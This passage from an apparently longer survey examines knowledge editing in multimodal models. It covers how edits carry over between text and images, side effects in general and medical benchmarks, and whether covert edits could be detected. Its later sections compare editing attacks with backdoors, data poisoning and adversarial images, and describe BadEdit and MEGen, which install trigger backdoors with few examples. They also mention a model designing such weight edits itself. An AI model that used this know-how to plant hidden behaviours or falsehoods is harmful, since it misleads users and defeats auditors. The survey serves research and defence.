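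It has three sets of test edits. In the first set (920 edits), the editor changes what the model recognises in a photo, then asks for a fact about the newly named thing. In the second (982 edits), the editor changes a fact in text and asks about it with a photo. In the third (also 982 edits), the editor changes a fact using a question with a photo and asks about it in text. The edits in this third set include a reason, such as a player's transfer, to show that the fact has changed and not the identity of the person in the photo.

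The table shows results on InstructBLIP. Each cell gives the success rate on the edit itself, then how often the change carried over, both in percent.

| Method | Recognition edit, then a fact about the photo | Text edit, then a photo | Photo edit, then text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned connector | 90 / 38 | 92 / 88 | 85 / 76 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 98 / 9 | 99 / 90 | 92 / 86 |
| MEND on the language model | 89 / 9 | 66 / 56 | 71 / 51 |
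| IKE | 68 / 49 | 81 / 74 | 72 / 48 |

The high figures for fine-tuning are suspect here too, because in the last two columns the answer that counts as carried over is identical to the planted one. If the editor teaches the model that *Invisible Man* was written in Sanskrit, a model that answers "Sanskrit" to everything passes both tests. The fine-tuned language model kept only 4% of its unrelated answers after text edits, so it may have been doing nearly that. Zhang and colleagues warn that high carry-over with low locality may just be overfitting.

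Recognition edits are a better test because the answer to the follow-up question was never part of the edit. A model edited to identify a pictured book as *The Pilgrim's Progress*, for example, should also say that the book was written in English. The fine-tuned language model answered such questions correctly 9% of the time. It had learned to name the book but mostly didn't use the name to recall other facts about it.

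MEND provides the best evidence that edits made by changing weights really transfer from text to images. After text edits, the new answer appeared 66% of the time in text and 56% of the time with a photo, while 79% of unrelated answers stayed the same. This evidence comes from only one model, because on MiniGPT-v2 just 3% of MEND's text edits worked even in text.

Zhang and colleagues also found that recognition edits carried over better when they changed the connector, while factual edits carried over better when they changed the language model. On a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision, fine-tuning the connector planted 96% of the photo edits, but only 5% carried over to text.

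Even that 5% may be too high, because *MC-MKE* paired its "text" questions with a plain black picture. The connector was therefore still running, as it wouldn't be for a question with no picture. The paper included the picture to keep the input format the same, and found that the choice of blank picture made little difference to an unedited model.

SERAC carried text edits over to photos 26% of the time for Fang and colleagues and 90% for Zhang and colleagues, but the two studies ran different systems under that name. The *MC-MKE* version has a classifier that reads images, and it passes related questions to a copy of the model whose language part has been fine-tuned on the edit. Its success and carry-over rates are therefore exactly those of the fine-tuned language model.

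### Does the model keep the fact in two places?

In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (June 2026), Fu, Wang and colleagues edited facts using pictures and text together, then asked about them in text alone. They report that models often went back to the old answer, which they call "editing decoupling failure". They didn't test pictures alone, since a picture on its own doesn't contain a question.

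The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite questions from MMKE-Bench so that each fact had one version with the name and no picture, one with a picture and no name, and one with both. The next table shows how often three models gave exactly the new answer, first with a picture and then in text alone. FiNE edits individual neurons, and DECODE is the researchers' own method.

| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
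|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 |
| SERAC | 100 / 28 | 100 / 27 | 100 / 28 |
| FiNE | 86 / 68 | 97 / 93 | 92 / 80 |
| DECODE | 92 / 96 | 91 / 94 | 98 / 93 |

The failure is less general than its name suggests. Fine-tuning hardly reverted, though it again did a lot of damage elsewhere. FiNE lost 18 points on InstructBLIP but only 4 on LLaVA. SERAC lost the most, probably because its classifier doesn't match a text-only question with the stored picture question, so the unedited model answers. SERAC's loss therefore isn't evidence of where a model stores its facts.

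The direct evidence for two stores comes from comparing neurons. Fu and colleagues scored each neuron in the language model by how strongly it pushed the output towards the answer, then compared the top neurons for different versions of a question. In InstructBLIP, the top neurons for the text and picture versions overlapped by only about 2%. When the name was added to the picture, the top neurons still overlapped by about 93% with those for the picture alone. So an edit made with a picture should mostly change the neurons InstructBLIP uses for pictures and leave those it uses for text unchanged. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between text and pictures was higher, at around 30%.

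These neurons probably don't store the fact. One of the paper's examples is the question of which country the Angora rabbit comes from. For the picture version, InstructBLIP's top neuron mostly promotes words like "hole" and "golf".

DECODE provides a more direct test because it edits the picture neurons and the text neurons one after the other, and the paper reports scores after each stage. After DECODE had changed only LLaVA's picture neurons, the model gave the new answer 89% of the time with a picture and 64% of the time in text. SERAC's 27% is probably close to what the unedited model scores in text, so editing the picture neurons must have changed many of the text answers too. That should not happen if the two groups held separate copies of a fact. Changing only the text neurons produced the new answer 66% of the time in text and 26% of the time with a picture.

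In LLaVA, edits seem to carry over more easily from pictures to text than from text to pictures. Edits appear to carry over even more in InstructBLIP, but the row for its picture-only stage is almost identical to the final row of a different run, which may be a mistake in the table. Overall, the evidence fits two partly separate routes to an answer better than two separate copies of the fact.

### Where different kinds of knowledge sit

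Zhou and colleagues asked the related question of whether different kinds of knowledge depend on different parts of BLIP-2. They compared entities ("What animal is this?"), relations ("What is this person's profession?") and actions ("What is the woman doing?"). They used the three-run search described earlier, and also edited different layers to see where an edit worked best.

In the language model, knowledge about entities depended most on the first of four blocks of layers, knowledge about relations on the second, and knowledge about actions on the third. Editing only the language model worked better than editing only the visual encoder or only the connector for all three kinds of knowledge. The advantage was smallest for entities and largest for actions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most knowledge about actions is in the language model, while knowledge about entities is more spread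 out.

That conclusion fits the two steps, because naming an animal is mostly recognition, which starts in the visual encoder. But the best place to edit an answer isn't necessarily where the model stores it, because a change late in the model can override what the earlier parts produce.

The kind of knowledge being edited also affects how well an edit carries over to new photos. When Zhou and colleagues used ROME to edit relations, the new answer appeared for 64% of reworded questions but only 33% of new photos. For actions, the figures were 90% and 53%. Their own method still produced the new answer for only 60% of new photos of an action, compared with 98% of reworded questions.

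*Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) attributes such gaps to methods that fit the edit to a single example. The edit then picks up incidental features of that example, such as the photo's background or the question's phrasing. Two pictures that mean the same thing to a person can also produce very different internal signals in the model, so an edit that works for one may not work for the other.

The paper counts an edit as robust only if the new answer appears for every image-and-question pair in the edit's neighbourhood, which it calls a "knowledge unit", so an edit with 90% generality fails. The proposed method alters the model's internal signals for the edited example in ways that make the new answer less likely, then trains the edited layer to treat all these variants alike. Every member of a knowledge unit includes an image, so an edit could meet the definition and the model could still give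 its old answer when someone asks in text alone.

### When the model draws the picture

Some newer models, called unified multimodal models, generate images as well as text. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, published in June 2026, tested whether editing a fact in text also changes the images these models generate. For example, a model edited to describe apples as blue should also generate a blue apple when asked for an apple.

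The researchers built a benchmark of 2,971 edits and applied three methods (MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit) to three models (Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2). The prompts for generating images never mentioned the old or new answer. A large vision-language model judged whether each generated image showed the edited fact.

The best combination, PMET on BLIP3o-4B, gave the new answer in text 76% of the time and drew it 18.5% of the time. OmniGen2 reached 92% in text on edits to relations, such as a person's occupation, but only 13% in drawings. The text scores are lenient because they check only the first token of the answer, and some of the drawing tests are close to impossible. For example, a picture of a book rarely shows who wrote it, and edits about creators were among the least successful. The researchers also applied the edits one after another, so the results may not match the effect of a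 single edit.

Success rates rose in every case when the edited model first wrote out the information it had about the subject and then generated the image, but the gains varied widely. With PMET, the rate rose from 10% to 28% for Ovis-U1 and by less than one point for BLIP3o-4B.

The proposed explanation is that the edit barely changes the signal the language model supplies to the part that draws. In 100 sampled cases from Ovis-U1, a PMET edit alone moved this signal by 0.018 on a scale where 0 means no change in direction. When the model first wrote the fact out, the signal moved by 0.154, more than eight times as far. But a bigger shift doesn't guarantee a better drawing. The edits had the strongest effect on BLIP3o-4B's language model, yet writing the fact down improved its drawings least.

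### What this means for hiding an edit

None of these studies tested whether anyone could find a hidden edit, so the consequences for attackers and defenders are inferred from the studies' numbers.

An edit reaches fewer people if it doesn't carry over between text and images. Suppose an attacker uses ROME to plant a false fact in LLaVA-1.5 through text, and half the people who ask about it use a photo. At the rates Fang and colleagues report, about 64% of all those asking would get the false answer (the average of 97.8% for text and 30.7% for photos). An attacker who cares mainly about photos would do worse, unless they made the edit with pictures.

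A partial edit also makes the model's answers contradict each other, which anyone can check for by asking the question both in text alone and with the photo. The same two rates imply that at least 67 of every 100 ROME edits produce the new answer in text but not with the photo (97.8 − 30.7 = 67.1). An attacker who edits only the connector leaves this contradiction in every edit that works on photos, because the text answer doesn't change.

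This check is useful because it needs neither an answer key nor access to the weights. A tester who doesn't know where a building is can still notice that the model puts it in two cities. In their ethics statement, Fu and colleagues warn that editing could be used to plant misinformation or "stealthy behavioral changes", and they suggest adversarial testing with questions split into text and picture versions. A tester could look in the same way for the mismatch that *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* warns about, between what a model writes and what it draws.

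False alarms would be the main difficulty. Unedited models also contradict themselves, usually because they don't recognise what is in the photo. If a model did this for 5% of landmarks, a check of 10,000 landmarks would flag about 500 unedited ones alongside a single planted falsehood. Also asking "What is this building?" would remove many of these false alarms, because the check could then flag only the landmarks that the model names correctly but still places in two different cities.

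An attacker who expects the check can try to pass it with a method such as DECODE, which is designed to make text and picture answers agree. Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between them to less than one point in tests by Fang and colleagues. But the fine-tuned model then got most questions about other subjects wrong, so a tester who showed it a few more books would still have noticed a problem.

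## What else changes when a multimodal model is edited?

Fine-tuning a model on one book's author can spoil its answers about other books. Standard locality tests often miss this damage because their questions are unrelated to the edit. Several later benchmarks still take those questions from the same two collections that Cheng and colleagues used in 2023.

Since 2025, several groups have tested edited multimodal models on questions more closely related to the edit, and they found damage with most of the editing methods they tried. None of these groups tried to hide their edits.

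### Questions closer to the edit

*ComprehendEdit* (Ma, Hong and colleagues) illustrates the problem using a model that calls a parrot an eagle. After an edit corrects this, the model can still say who came up with the butterfly effect, but it calls a gorilla a parrot.

To measure this, they take questions from the same dataset as the edit that the model answered correctly beforehand, and count how many it still gets right. In slightly simplified notation, their Knowledge Preservation Index is

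$$\mathrm{KPI}=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1\{f(i',x';\theta_e)=y'\}\big]$$

where $(i',x',y')$ is one of those pictures with its question and correct answer. They test each edit on the four most similar and four least similar questions, ranking them once by picture and once by wording.

An unedited model should score 100% by construction, but the edited models scored far lower. In the main comparison on MMEdit's visual questions, the chart scales stop at 16% for BLIP-2 and 25% for MiniGPT-4. Ma and colleagues also built a method, HICE, which first decides whether a question is related to the edit and adds demonstrations to the prompt only if it is. In a separate test on MiniGPT-4, HICE had a text locality of 99.6% and an image locality of 81.6%, but it kept only 8.8% of the nearby correct answers when they were ranked by picture and 46.3% when they were ranked by wording.

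These figures are low enough to raise doubts about the scoring. Half of the test questions were the ones least like the edit, and the results include no score for an unedited model to confirm that it reaches 100%. A comparison within the study is more informative. MEND kept many more correct answers on ComprehendEdit, which draws on several datasets, than on MMEdit's questions, which come from one. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the greater differences between ComprehendEdit's questions. That fits the algebra for text models, in which an edit disturbs the inputs most similar to it.

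### The same question about another picture

*Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photo of a boy in black shoes. A model calls the shoes green, and an editor corrects the answer to "black". The edited model then also answers "black" when asked nearly the same question about a photo of yellow shoes, and even when given no photo.

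They call this "transient blindness", meaning that the edited model reacts to the wording of the question and neglects the picture. (Despite the name, nothing in their tests suggests that it wears off.) Their test framework, De-VQA, looks for it by mixing questions and pictures. For each edit, it finds a similar question in the same dataset whose correct answer differs from the new one. It then recombines the edited question, the similar one and unrelated ones with each other's pictures, or with no picture. This gives three kinds of test:

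- Random-image locality combines the edited question with an unrelated picture, or the edited picture with an unrelated question.
- No-image locality uses the edited question or the similar one without a picture.
- Consistent-image locality combines the edited question and picture with the similar question and its picture.

Under the paper's formulas, a model passes these tests if it gives any answer except the planted one. The next table shows the percentage of tests MiniGPT-4 passed on MMEdit's visual questions, first for the two standard tests and then for six of the seven new ones.

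| Question | Picture | MEND | MEND with the remedy below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | None | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Unrelated | Its own | 88.7 | 69.0 |
| Edited | Unrelated | 3.0 | 62.0 |
| Edited | None | 8.5 | 76.0 |
| Edited | Similar | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| Similar | None | 23.0 | 88.0 |
| Similar | The edited one | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| Similar | Its own | 82.8 | 81.4 |

After a MEND edit, the model gave the planted answer 99% of the time when asked the edited question about a similar picture, although MEND appears to have few side effects in the first two rows.

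The last two rows suggest that "blindness" is too strong a word. When asked a similar question, the model gave the planted answer 97.5% of the time with the edited picture but only about 17% with the picture that belonged to that question, so it was still using the picture. The test in the second-to-last row is partly unfair. If the similar question is close to a rewording of the edited one, the planted answer is correct for the edited picture, and De-VQA would count as a failure what a text generality test counts as a success. The tables also have no row for an unedited model, which would sometimes guess "black" for shoes it can't see.

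To find the cause, Han and colleagues traced which parts of the input influenced the answer most. They started from the model's final internal state, picked out the earlier positions that contributed most to it, and repeated this layer by layer. As a check, they masked everything else in the top few layers, and the models kept at least 87% of their performance. They then compared the picture's influence with the text's. MEND sharply reduced the picture's influence in the last few layers, the ones it had edited.

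When the test input resembled the edit, MEND shifted the model's output more than 40 times as far at the text's positions as at the picture's positions.

Their remedy adds a term to the loss that MEND's auxiliary networks minimise during training:

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{edit}} + L_{\text{unrelated}} + L_{\text{near}}, \qquad L_{\text{near}}=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{before}}\,\|\,p_{\text{after}})$$

The first term rewards the new answer, and the second penalises changes on unrelated inputs. The new third term penalises changes on three kinds of nearby input, such as the edited question with no picture.

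Han and colleagues report that this remedy improves locality by 17% on average. The figure matches the average gain over MEND in percentage points, across two models and two datasets, if the seven new tests and the two standard ones are weighted equally. The gains range from about 7 points to about 30. Some of the improvement comes from training on three of the seven new kinds of test. But the pass rate also rose from 1% to 52% when the edited question was paired with a similar picture, a combination that wasn't in the training.

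The remedy lowered BLIP-2's standard image locality on MMEdit's questions from 96% to 80%. Even with the remedy, MiniGPT-4 gave the planted answer to 48% of questions about similar pictures.

### Biden's full name

An edit made with a picture can also damage a model's answers to text-only questions. In one example from *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) edited a model to identify a photo of Joe Biden as Donald Trump. When they then asked in text alone, "What is the full name of Biden?", the model answered "Donald Trump".

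They call this Entity Identity Confusion and built a benchmark, EC-Bench, to find out what had changed. EC-Bench also includes questions about facts that are true of only one of the two people, such as where the person in the photo went to university. If the edit worked properly, the model should give Trump's university. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5, in percent.

| Method | New name for the photo | New name when asked about the old person in text | Old person's facts for the photo | New person's facts for the photo |
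|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuned vision side | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |

The scoring must give partial credit, because an unedited model wouldn't call Biden "Trump" a quarter of the time. The unedited model's scores in the two columns of facts also add up to more than 100%, although no single answer can be right for both people. The comparison with the unedited row therefore matters more than the percentages themselves.

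After a MEND edit, the model gives the new name for the person in a photo but states facts about the original person as often as it did before. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model edited to call Biden "Trump" still recognises Biden and has learned a shortcut from him to the name "Trump". The edit trained the model only to produce a string of words, and the shortcut was one way to do that.

Wu and colleagues link this to research on how models recall facts. Early layers combine the parts of a name or picture into a representation of one person, and middle layers then add facts about that person. By default, MEND and fine-tuning change late layers, after the model has recognised Biden. When the edits were moved to early layers of LLaVA-1.5, confusion fell from 99.1% to 45.1% for fine-tuning and from 97.2% to 59.7% for MEND. MEND still planted nearly as many new names, and its image locality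 rose from 86.8% to 97.2%.

Fine-tuning the vision side inevitably left the confusion rate unchanged, because text questions don't pass through that side. But the edit changed 81% of the answers in the image locality test, which here used visually similar subjects.

Another explanation for some of the confusion is that the model learned to say "Donald Trump" whenever someone asks for a full name. Asking for Barack Obama's full name would show whether the error is specific to Biden, but the main results include no such control. This explanation seems more likely for fine-tuning, which left only 59% of unrelated text answers unchanged, than for MEND, which left 81% unchanged.

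An attacker who edits what a model recognises might therefore not get the false facts they wanted. Suppose they make LLaVA call the Sagrada Família the Almudena Cathedral, hoping it will then place the building in Madrid. If the edit behaves like the MEND edits in the table, the model will usually name the wrong church but still say "Barcelona" when asked which city it is in. The model may also answer "the Almudena Cathedral" when someone asks in text for the full name of the Sagrada Família.

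### Water birds and their backgrounds

An edit can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "evidence misgrounding" in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. The edited model gives the right answer on the original photo but is still sensitive to details like the background.

Their test set, WATERBIRD-EDIT, pairs bird photos with the question of whether the bird is a land bird or a water bird. They chose 500 photos for which a model had given the wrong answer and edited the model to correct its answers one after another. They then asked the same question about a different photo of each species. The right answer depends only on the species, whether or not the background includes water. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the new photos.

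| Bird and background | Fine-tuning | LiveEdit | VICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird, water | 60.9 | 84.3 | 88.7 |
| Water bird, land | 80.6 | 84.9 | 94.6 |
| Land bird, water | 98.5 | 67.7 | 96.2 |
| Land bird, land | 94.3 | 96.2 | 93.7 |
| All photos | 85.2 | 83.8 | 93.4 |
| Gap between all photos and the worst group | 24.3 | 16.1 | 4.7 |

LiveEdit changes the model's internal signals while the model runs. VICE, a new method by Wang and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged. It stores each edit in a memory with a written summary of the relevant visual evidence, and adds both to the prompt when a question seems related to the edit.

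Fine-tuning did worst on water birds photographed on water, which should be the easiest water birds to recognise. This may be because of the photos used for the edits. They had to be ones the model got wrong, so only 18 showed a water bird on water, while 107 showed a land bird on water. The corrected answer was therefore "land" for 86% of the photos with water in the background, which may have taught the model to associate water with land birds. LiveEdit made the most errors on land birds photographed on water. That is a more natural mistake, and the unedited model may already have been making it.

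Hiding the background raised LiveEdit's score from 83.8% to 92.4% and fine-tuning's from 85.2% to 87.8%, so the background had been lowering both scores, though only slightly for fine-tuning. VICE's score fell from 93.4% to 89.0%. Wang and colleagues emphasise that it remained strong, but the drop could mean that VICE had been relying partly on the background, or that cut-out birds are unusual inputs for the model.

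The test has only two possible answers, and the scores were measured after 500 successive edits, so they don't show how much a single planted falsehood would depend on the image's background. If the effect also occurs with a single edit, the model might give a false location for the basilica when the photo has a blue sky but not when it was taken at night.

Results for LiveEdit also show how much the choice of locality test matters. Wang and colleagues list it as preserving 100% of unrelated answers after a single edit to LLaVA-1.5, both on text-only questions and on questions with images. But when Han and colleagues ran no-image tests on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, the models edited with LiveEdit gave the planted answer every time.

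### Side effects in medical images

In medicine, locality tests are likely to use questions that people really ask. *MedMKEB*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, makes false edits on purpose, replacing the right answer about a scan with the most similar wrong option. In one example, a model that correctly identifies a pulmonary nodule in a chest X-ray must instead call it a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The benchmark has 6,987 such questions. Its locality tests use medical questions unrelated to the edit. The next table gives percentages for BLIP-2 and LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA.

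| Model and method | New answer given | Unrelated text answers kept | Unrelated image answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned language model | 100.0 | 57.6 | 14.4 |
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned connector | 99.1 | 100.0 | 4.9 |
| BLIP-2, MEND | 99.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 |
| LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned language model | 94.5 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned connector | 68.7 | 100.0 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-Med, MEND | 97.6 | 93.7 | 57.0 |

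Fine-tuning LLaVA-Med's language model to change one diagnosis also changed nearly all of its answers about other images. Even MEND, which did well on the general models, changed 43% of those answers.

Xu and colleagues attribute the low image scores to methods that mainly edit the language model and don't adjust the visual and text parts together. The focus on the language model is a weak explanation, because fine-tuning the connector did no better on these two models. The reported finding that fine-tuning the connector on Biomed-Qwen2-VL left only 1.2% of text answers unchanged also looks like a mistake, because a question without an image shouldn't pass through the connector.

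Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, chose their tests to match how clinicians work. Their benchmark, M³Bench, has 16,276 questions and checks whether an edit breaks answers that used to be right in five situations:

- the same question about an unrelated scan
- a different question about the same scan
- the same question about a scan from another machine or angle
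- a question about another finding in the same patient's images
- a question about the same patient's follow-up scan

Zhu and colleagues tested four medical models and two general ones. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, was best at installing the correction, which usually carried over well to similar cases. But it was exceptionally bad at preserving other answers, especially to different questions about the same scan, and the researchers call such failures "catastrophic locality violations". Methods that store edits separately and apply them only to similar inputs preserved other answers better, but they often failed to apply the correction when a patient had several findings at once.

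The suggested cause resembles the overlap between keys in text models. Zhu and colleagues found that the multimodal models they studied represent medical concepts as vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, a pattern they call a narrow cone. This makes it hard to change one concept without affecting the others.

Zhu and colleagues also scored the models' answers more realistically than many editing studies do, by letting the models write them in full. Editing software often uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct beginning of an answer and checks whether it predicts the next word. Zhu and colleagues note that editing scores are substantially lower without teacher forcing.

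A hospital may ask a model the same question about hundreds of scans, so an edit tied to the wording of that question could affect many patients. But a radiologist would probably notice if the model reported pleural effusion in every chest scan.

### Would the side effects give a covert edit away?

At first glance, covert edits of multimodal models should be easier to notice than the unchanged benchmark scores of edited text models suggest. Suppose an edit is meant to affect one query in 100,000 but leaks to similar questions and affects one in 1,000. A tester asking random questions would then need about 3,000, instead of about 300,000, for a 95% chance of hitting an affected one. Some symptoms are also easy to check without an answer key. For example, a tester can ask which city "this building" is in without attaching a photo. A confident answer such as "Madrid" would be a reason to examine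 the model further.

However, the researchers built their tests around the question they had edited, which a tester looking for a covert edit wouldn't know. Even unedited models often guess from the wording of a question when the picture is unclear, so a confident answer about a missing photo could be an ordinary fault.

An attacker could also choose one of the methods that do less damage. Some of these would be awkward to hide in a published model. VICE keeps its edits in a memory outside the model, and the methods that did less damage in M³Bench need extra stored weights and a rule for when to use them. Using MEND with the extra loss term or editing early layers changes the weights themselves, but this reduces the side effects without removing them. After MEND edits to LLaVA's early layers, confusion about names was still 59.7%, compared with 26.1% in the unedited model.

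It's also unclear how much of the damage comes from the models being multimodal. On text models, MEND and fine-tuning also badly damaged answers about similar subjects, while ROME left them mostly unchanged in Meng and colleagues' tests. The new tests include no results for ROME. If it is as precise with pictures as it was in those text tests, an attacker could avoid much of this damage, though Zhou and colleagues' results suggest the edit would then often fail on new photos.

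## How does an editing attack differ from a backdoor, poisoned data or an adversarial image?

An attacker who wants a model to say that the Sagrada Família is in Madrid can edit its weights, corrupt the examples that somebody else will train it on, or alter a photo and leave the model unchanged. They can also make the false answer appear only when the input contains a trigger, which makes the change a backdoor. A user who sees only the wrong answer can't tell which method the attacker used.

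### One false answer, four ways

In an editing attack, the attacker downloads a model, changes its weights so that it places a basilica from another city in Madrid, and publishes the altered copy. A tourist who uploads an ordinary photo of the basilica then gets the wrong city, if the edit carries over to new photos.

A model with a backdoor would usually give the same tourist the right answer. It outputs "Madrid" only if the input contains the trigger, such as a certain sticker in the photo or an odd phrase in the question. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the input. They could run an app that adds the phrase to other people's questions, or put the sticker on a wall that tourists photograph.

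In data poisoning, the attacker doesn't change the model directly, but publishes misleading photos and captions online and waits for a developer to train on them. If this works, the model answers "Madrid" when shown ordinary photos of the basilica, as it does after an edit. But the attacker can't test the finished model before its release, and the developer may never collect the examples.

An adversarial image doesn't change the model. The attacker adjusts the pixels of one photo, too slightly for people to notice, until the model takes the basilica for a building in Madrid. Anyone who asks about that copy gets the wrong city, but a tourist who asks about their own photo still gets "Barcelona".

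| | Editing attack | Backdoor | Data poisoning | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The weights, directly | The weights or the training data, and later the input | The training data | One input |
| Access needed | The weights | The weights or the training data, plus a way to get the trigger into inputs | A way to add examples to the training data | A way to get the image to a user, and usually a model to develop it on |
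| Amount of data | As little as one example per fact | About 15 examples by editing, often hundreds by poisoning | Tens of examples or more | One image and no training examples |
| Trigger | Not needed | Required | Not needed | Not needed |
| Who is affected | Anyone who asks about the subject | Anyone whose input contains the trigger | Anyone who asks about the subject | Anyone who uses that image |
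| How long it lasts | As long as people use the altered copy, unless later training removes it | The same | As long as people use the trained model, and the data can corrupt later models too | As long as the image circulates and the model misreads it |
| What it must hide, and from whom | The false answer from users and testers, and the altered weights from auditors | The trigger from people who see the input, and the altered weights from auditors | The bad examples from people who check the data, and the false answer from users and testers | The altered pixels from people who see the image |

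A tester who asks about the basilica will probably find an edit that has no trigger but miss a backdoor, which misleads only when the input contains its trigger. A backdoor is therefore a poor way to spread a falsehood to the public. It suits an attacker who controls the inputs, like the one in Dabholkar and colleagues' scenario who sends marked pictures to a screening model.

### A way in and a kind of behavior

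The columns overlap because the four names don't answer the same question. Editing and data poisoning are ways of putting a change into a model. If $f_\theta(i,x)$ is the model's answer to image $i$ and question $x$, they replace the weights $\theta$ with

$$\theta_{\text{edit}}=\theta+\Delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta_{\text{poison}}=\mathrm{Train}(D\cup D_{\text{bad}})$$

where $\Delta$ is a change the attacker computes, $D$ is the developer's training data and $D_{\text{bad}}$ is what the attacker adds to it. An adversarial image keeps $\theta$ and replaces $i$ with a slightly altered version.

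A backdoor is a kind of behavior. Whatever the new weights $\theta'$ are and however they got there, the model has a perfect backdoor if

$$f_{\theta'}(T(i,x))=y^*\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{\theta'}(i,x)=f_\theta(i,x)$$

where $T$ adds the trigger, $y^*$ is the attacker's answer, and $(i,x)$ is any input without the trigger. One attack can therefore be both an edit and a backdoor. The PoisonGPT edit about the moon landing had no trigger, so it was only an edit, while the backdoors that AI agents wrote into model weights in *TrojanMaxxing* were both.

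Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count any attack on a model's training or fine-tuning as poisoning and divide it into two kinds. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data and the victim does the training. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. An editing attack is closest to model poisoning, though a ROME edit doesn't involve a training run.

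Fendley and colleagues describe the simplest poisoning attacks as ones with a trigger, which others would call backdoors. They call the trigger in all other attacks an "identity trigger", after the mathematical function that returns its input unchanged. In their terms, a model trained to say that the basilica is in Madrid whenever it sees an ordinary photo of it would be poisoned with an identity trigger.

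A practical way to distinguish a narrow edit from a backdoor is to ask whether honest users would include the trigger without the attacker's help. Tourists photograph the Sagrada Família for their own reasons, but they don't type a meaningless string of letters before their question. The basilica could also be called a trigger, because the model gives the false answer only when it appears, but that definition would make every narrow edit a backdoor and the word would stop being useful.

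### Backdoors made by editing

In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt to treat a backdoor as a knowledge edit. They worked on two text-only models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their attacker gives others an edited model and later adds the trigger to prompts.

A planted fact should appear in answers about one subject, while a backdoor should work on inputs about any subject, as long as they contain the trigger. The model's internal signal for the trigger varies with the surrounding words, so Li and colleagues argue that a single key-value pair, as in ROME, can't represent it. They used several pairs, and also edited in clean examples of the same task to limit damage to the model's normal performance.

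In one of the four tests, the backdoor was meant to make the model answer "Hungarian" whenever a question about someone's native language contained the trigger, regardless of the true answer. Both models did so more than 99% of the time. In the other three tests, the trigger made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, assign a news story to the wrong topic or reply negatively about any subject. Each backdoor used 15 examples, and success across the four tests ranged from 96% to 100% when the prompt contained no worked examples.

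Ordinary fine-tuning can also reach a success rate of nearly 100%. The difference is in cost and side effects, as these results for GPT-2 XL and the sentiment backdoor show:

| | Fine-tuning on poisoned data | *BadEdit* |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 67,349 | 15 |
| Time | Over 2 hours | 2 minutes |
| Success with the trigger | 99.3% | 100% |
| Right answers on an unrelated conversation test (44.5% before the attack) | 31.6% | 44.3% |

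Li and colleagues also report that performance on clean inputs barely changed. On the sentiment task without worked examples, this is weak evidence, because GPT-2 XL scored 57.8% before and after the edit, and guessing between two answers would score about 50%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored 86.1% both times, which is better evidence, though individual answers could still have changed.

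The backdoors mostly survived further training. After the models were trained on the full clean dataset for each classification task, the sentiment and news backdoors still worked at least 99.9% of the time on GPT-2 XL. On GPT-J, they worked 89% and 85% of the time, respectively. The comparison attacks fell below 45%, but they had started from only 15 examples, far fewer than they were designed for.

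Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MEGen*, designed a backdoor for models that write free text. Earlier backdoors mostly forced a wrong label, such as "negative" for a good review. When the trigger is present, a model edited with MEGen is meant to complete the user's task, such as summarising an article, and include the attacker's content in the answer. The paper reports a high success rate after changing a small set of weights with a few examples. According to the 2024 preprint, the edit took fewer than 30 examples and 500 seconds on text models with about 7 billion parameters.

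Editing is well suited to installing a backdoor because the attacker wants the same two properties as an editor, with a trigger in place of the edited subject. The backdoor should work across different inputs that contain the trigger (generality) and leave the model's behavior on other inputs unchanged (locality). It is easy to confuse how a backdoor is installed with what it makes the model do. The preprint, for example, defines a backdoor attack as something done during training, then describes one made by editing a finished model.

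The preprint's scoring probably favours the attack slightly. The researchers searched each output for the planted content, had GPT-4 check the failures for successes the search had missed, and then checked the remaining failures by hand. They describe no matching check for outputs wrongly counted as successes.

*BadEdit* and *MEGen* required people to work out where and how to change the weights, but *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model can design and write such edits itself, at least on small text models.

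### Text triggers and image triggers

Backdoors in multimodal models have mostly come from poisoned data or altered training. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two ways an attacker can create them without the original training data.

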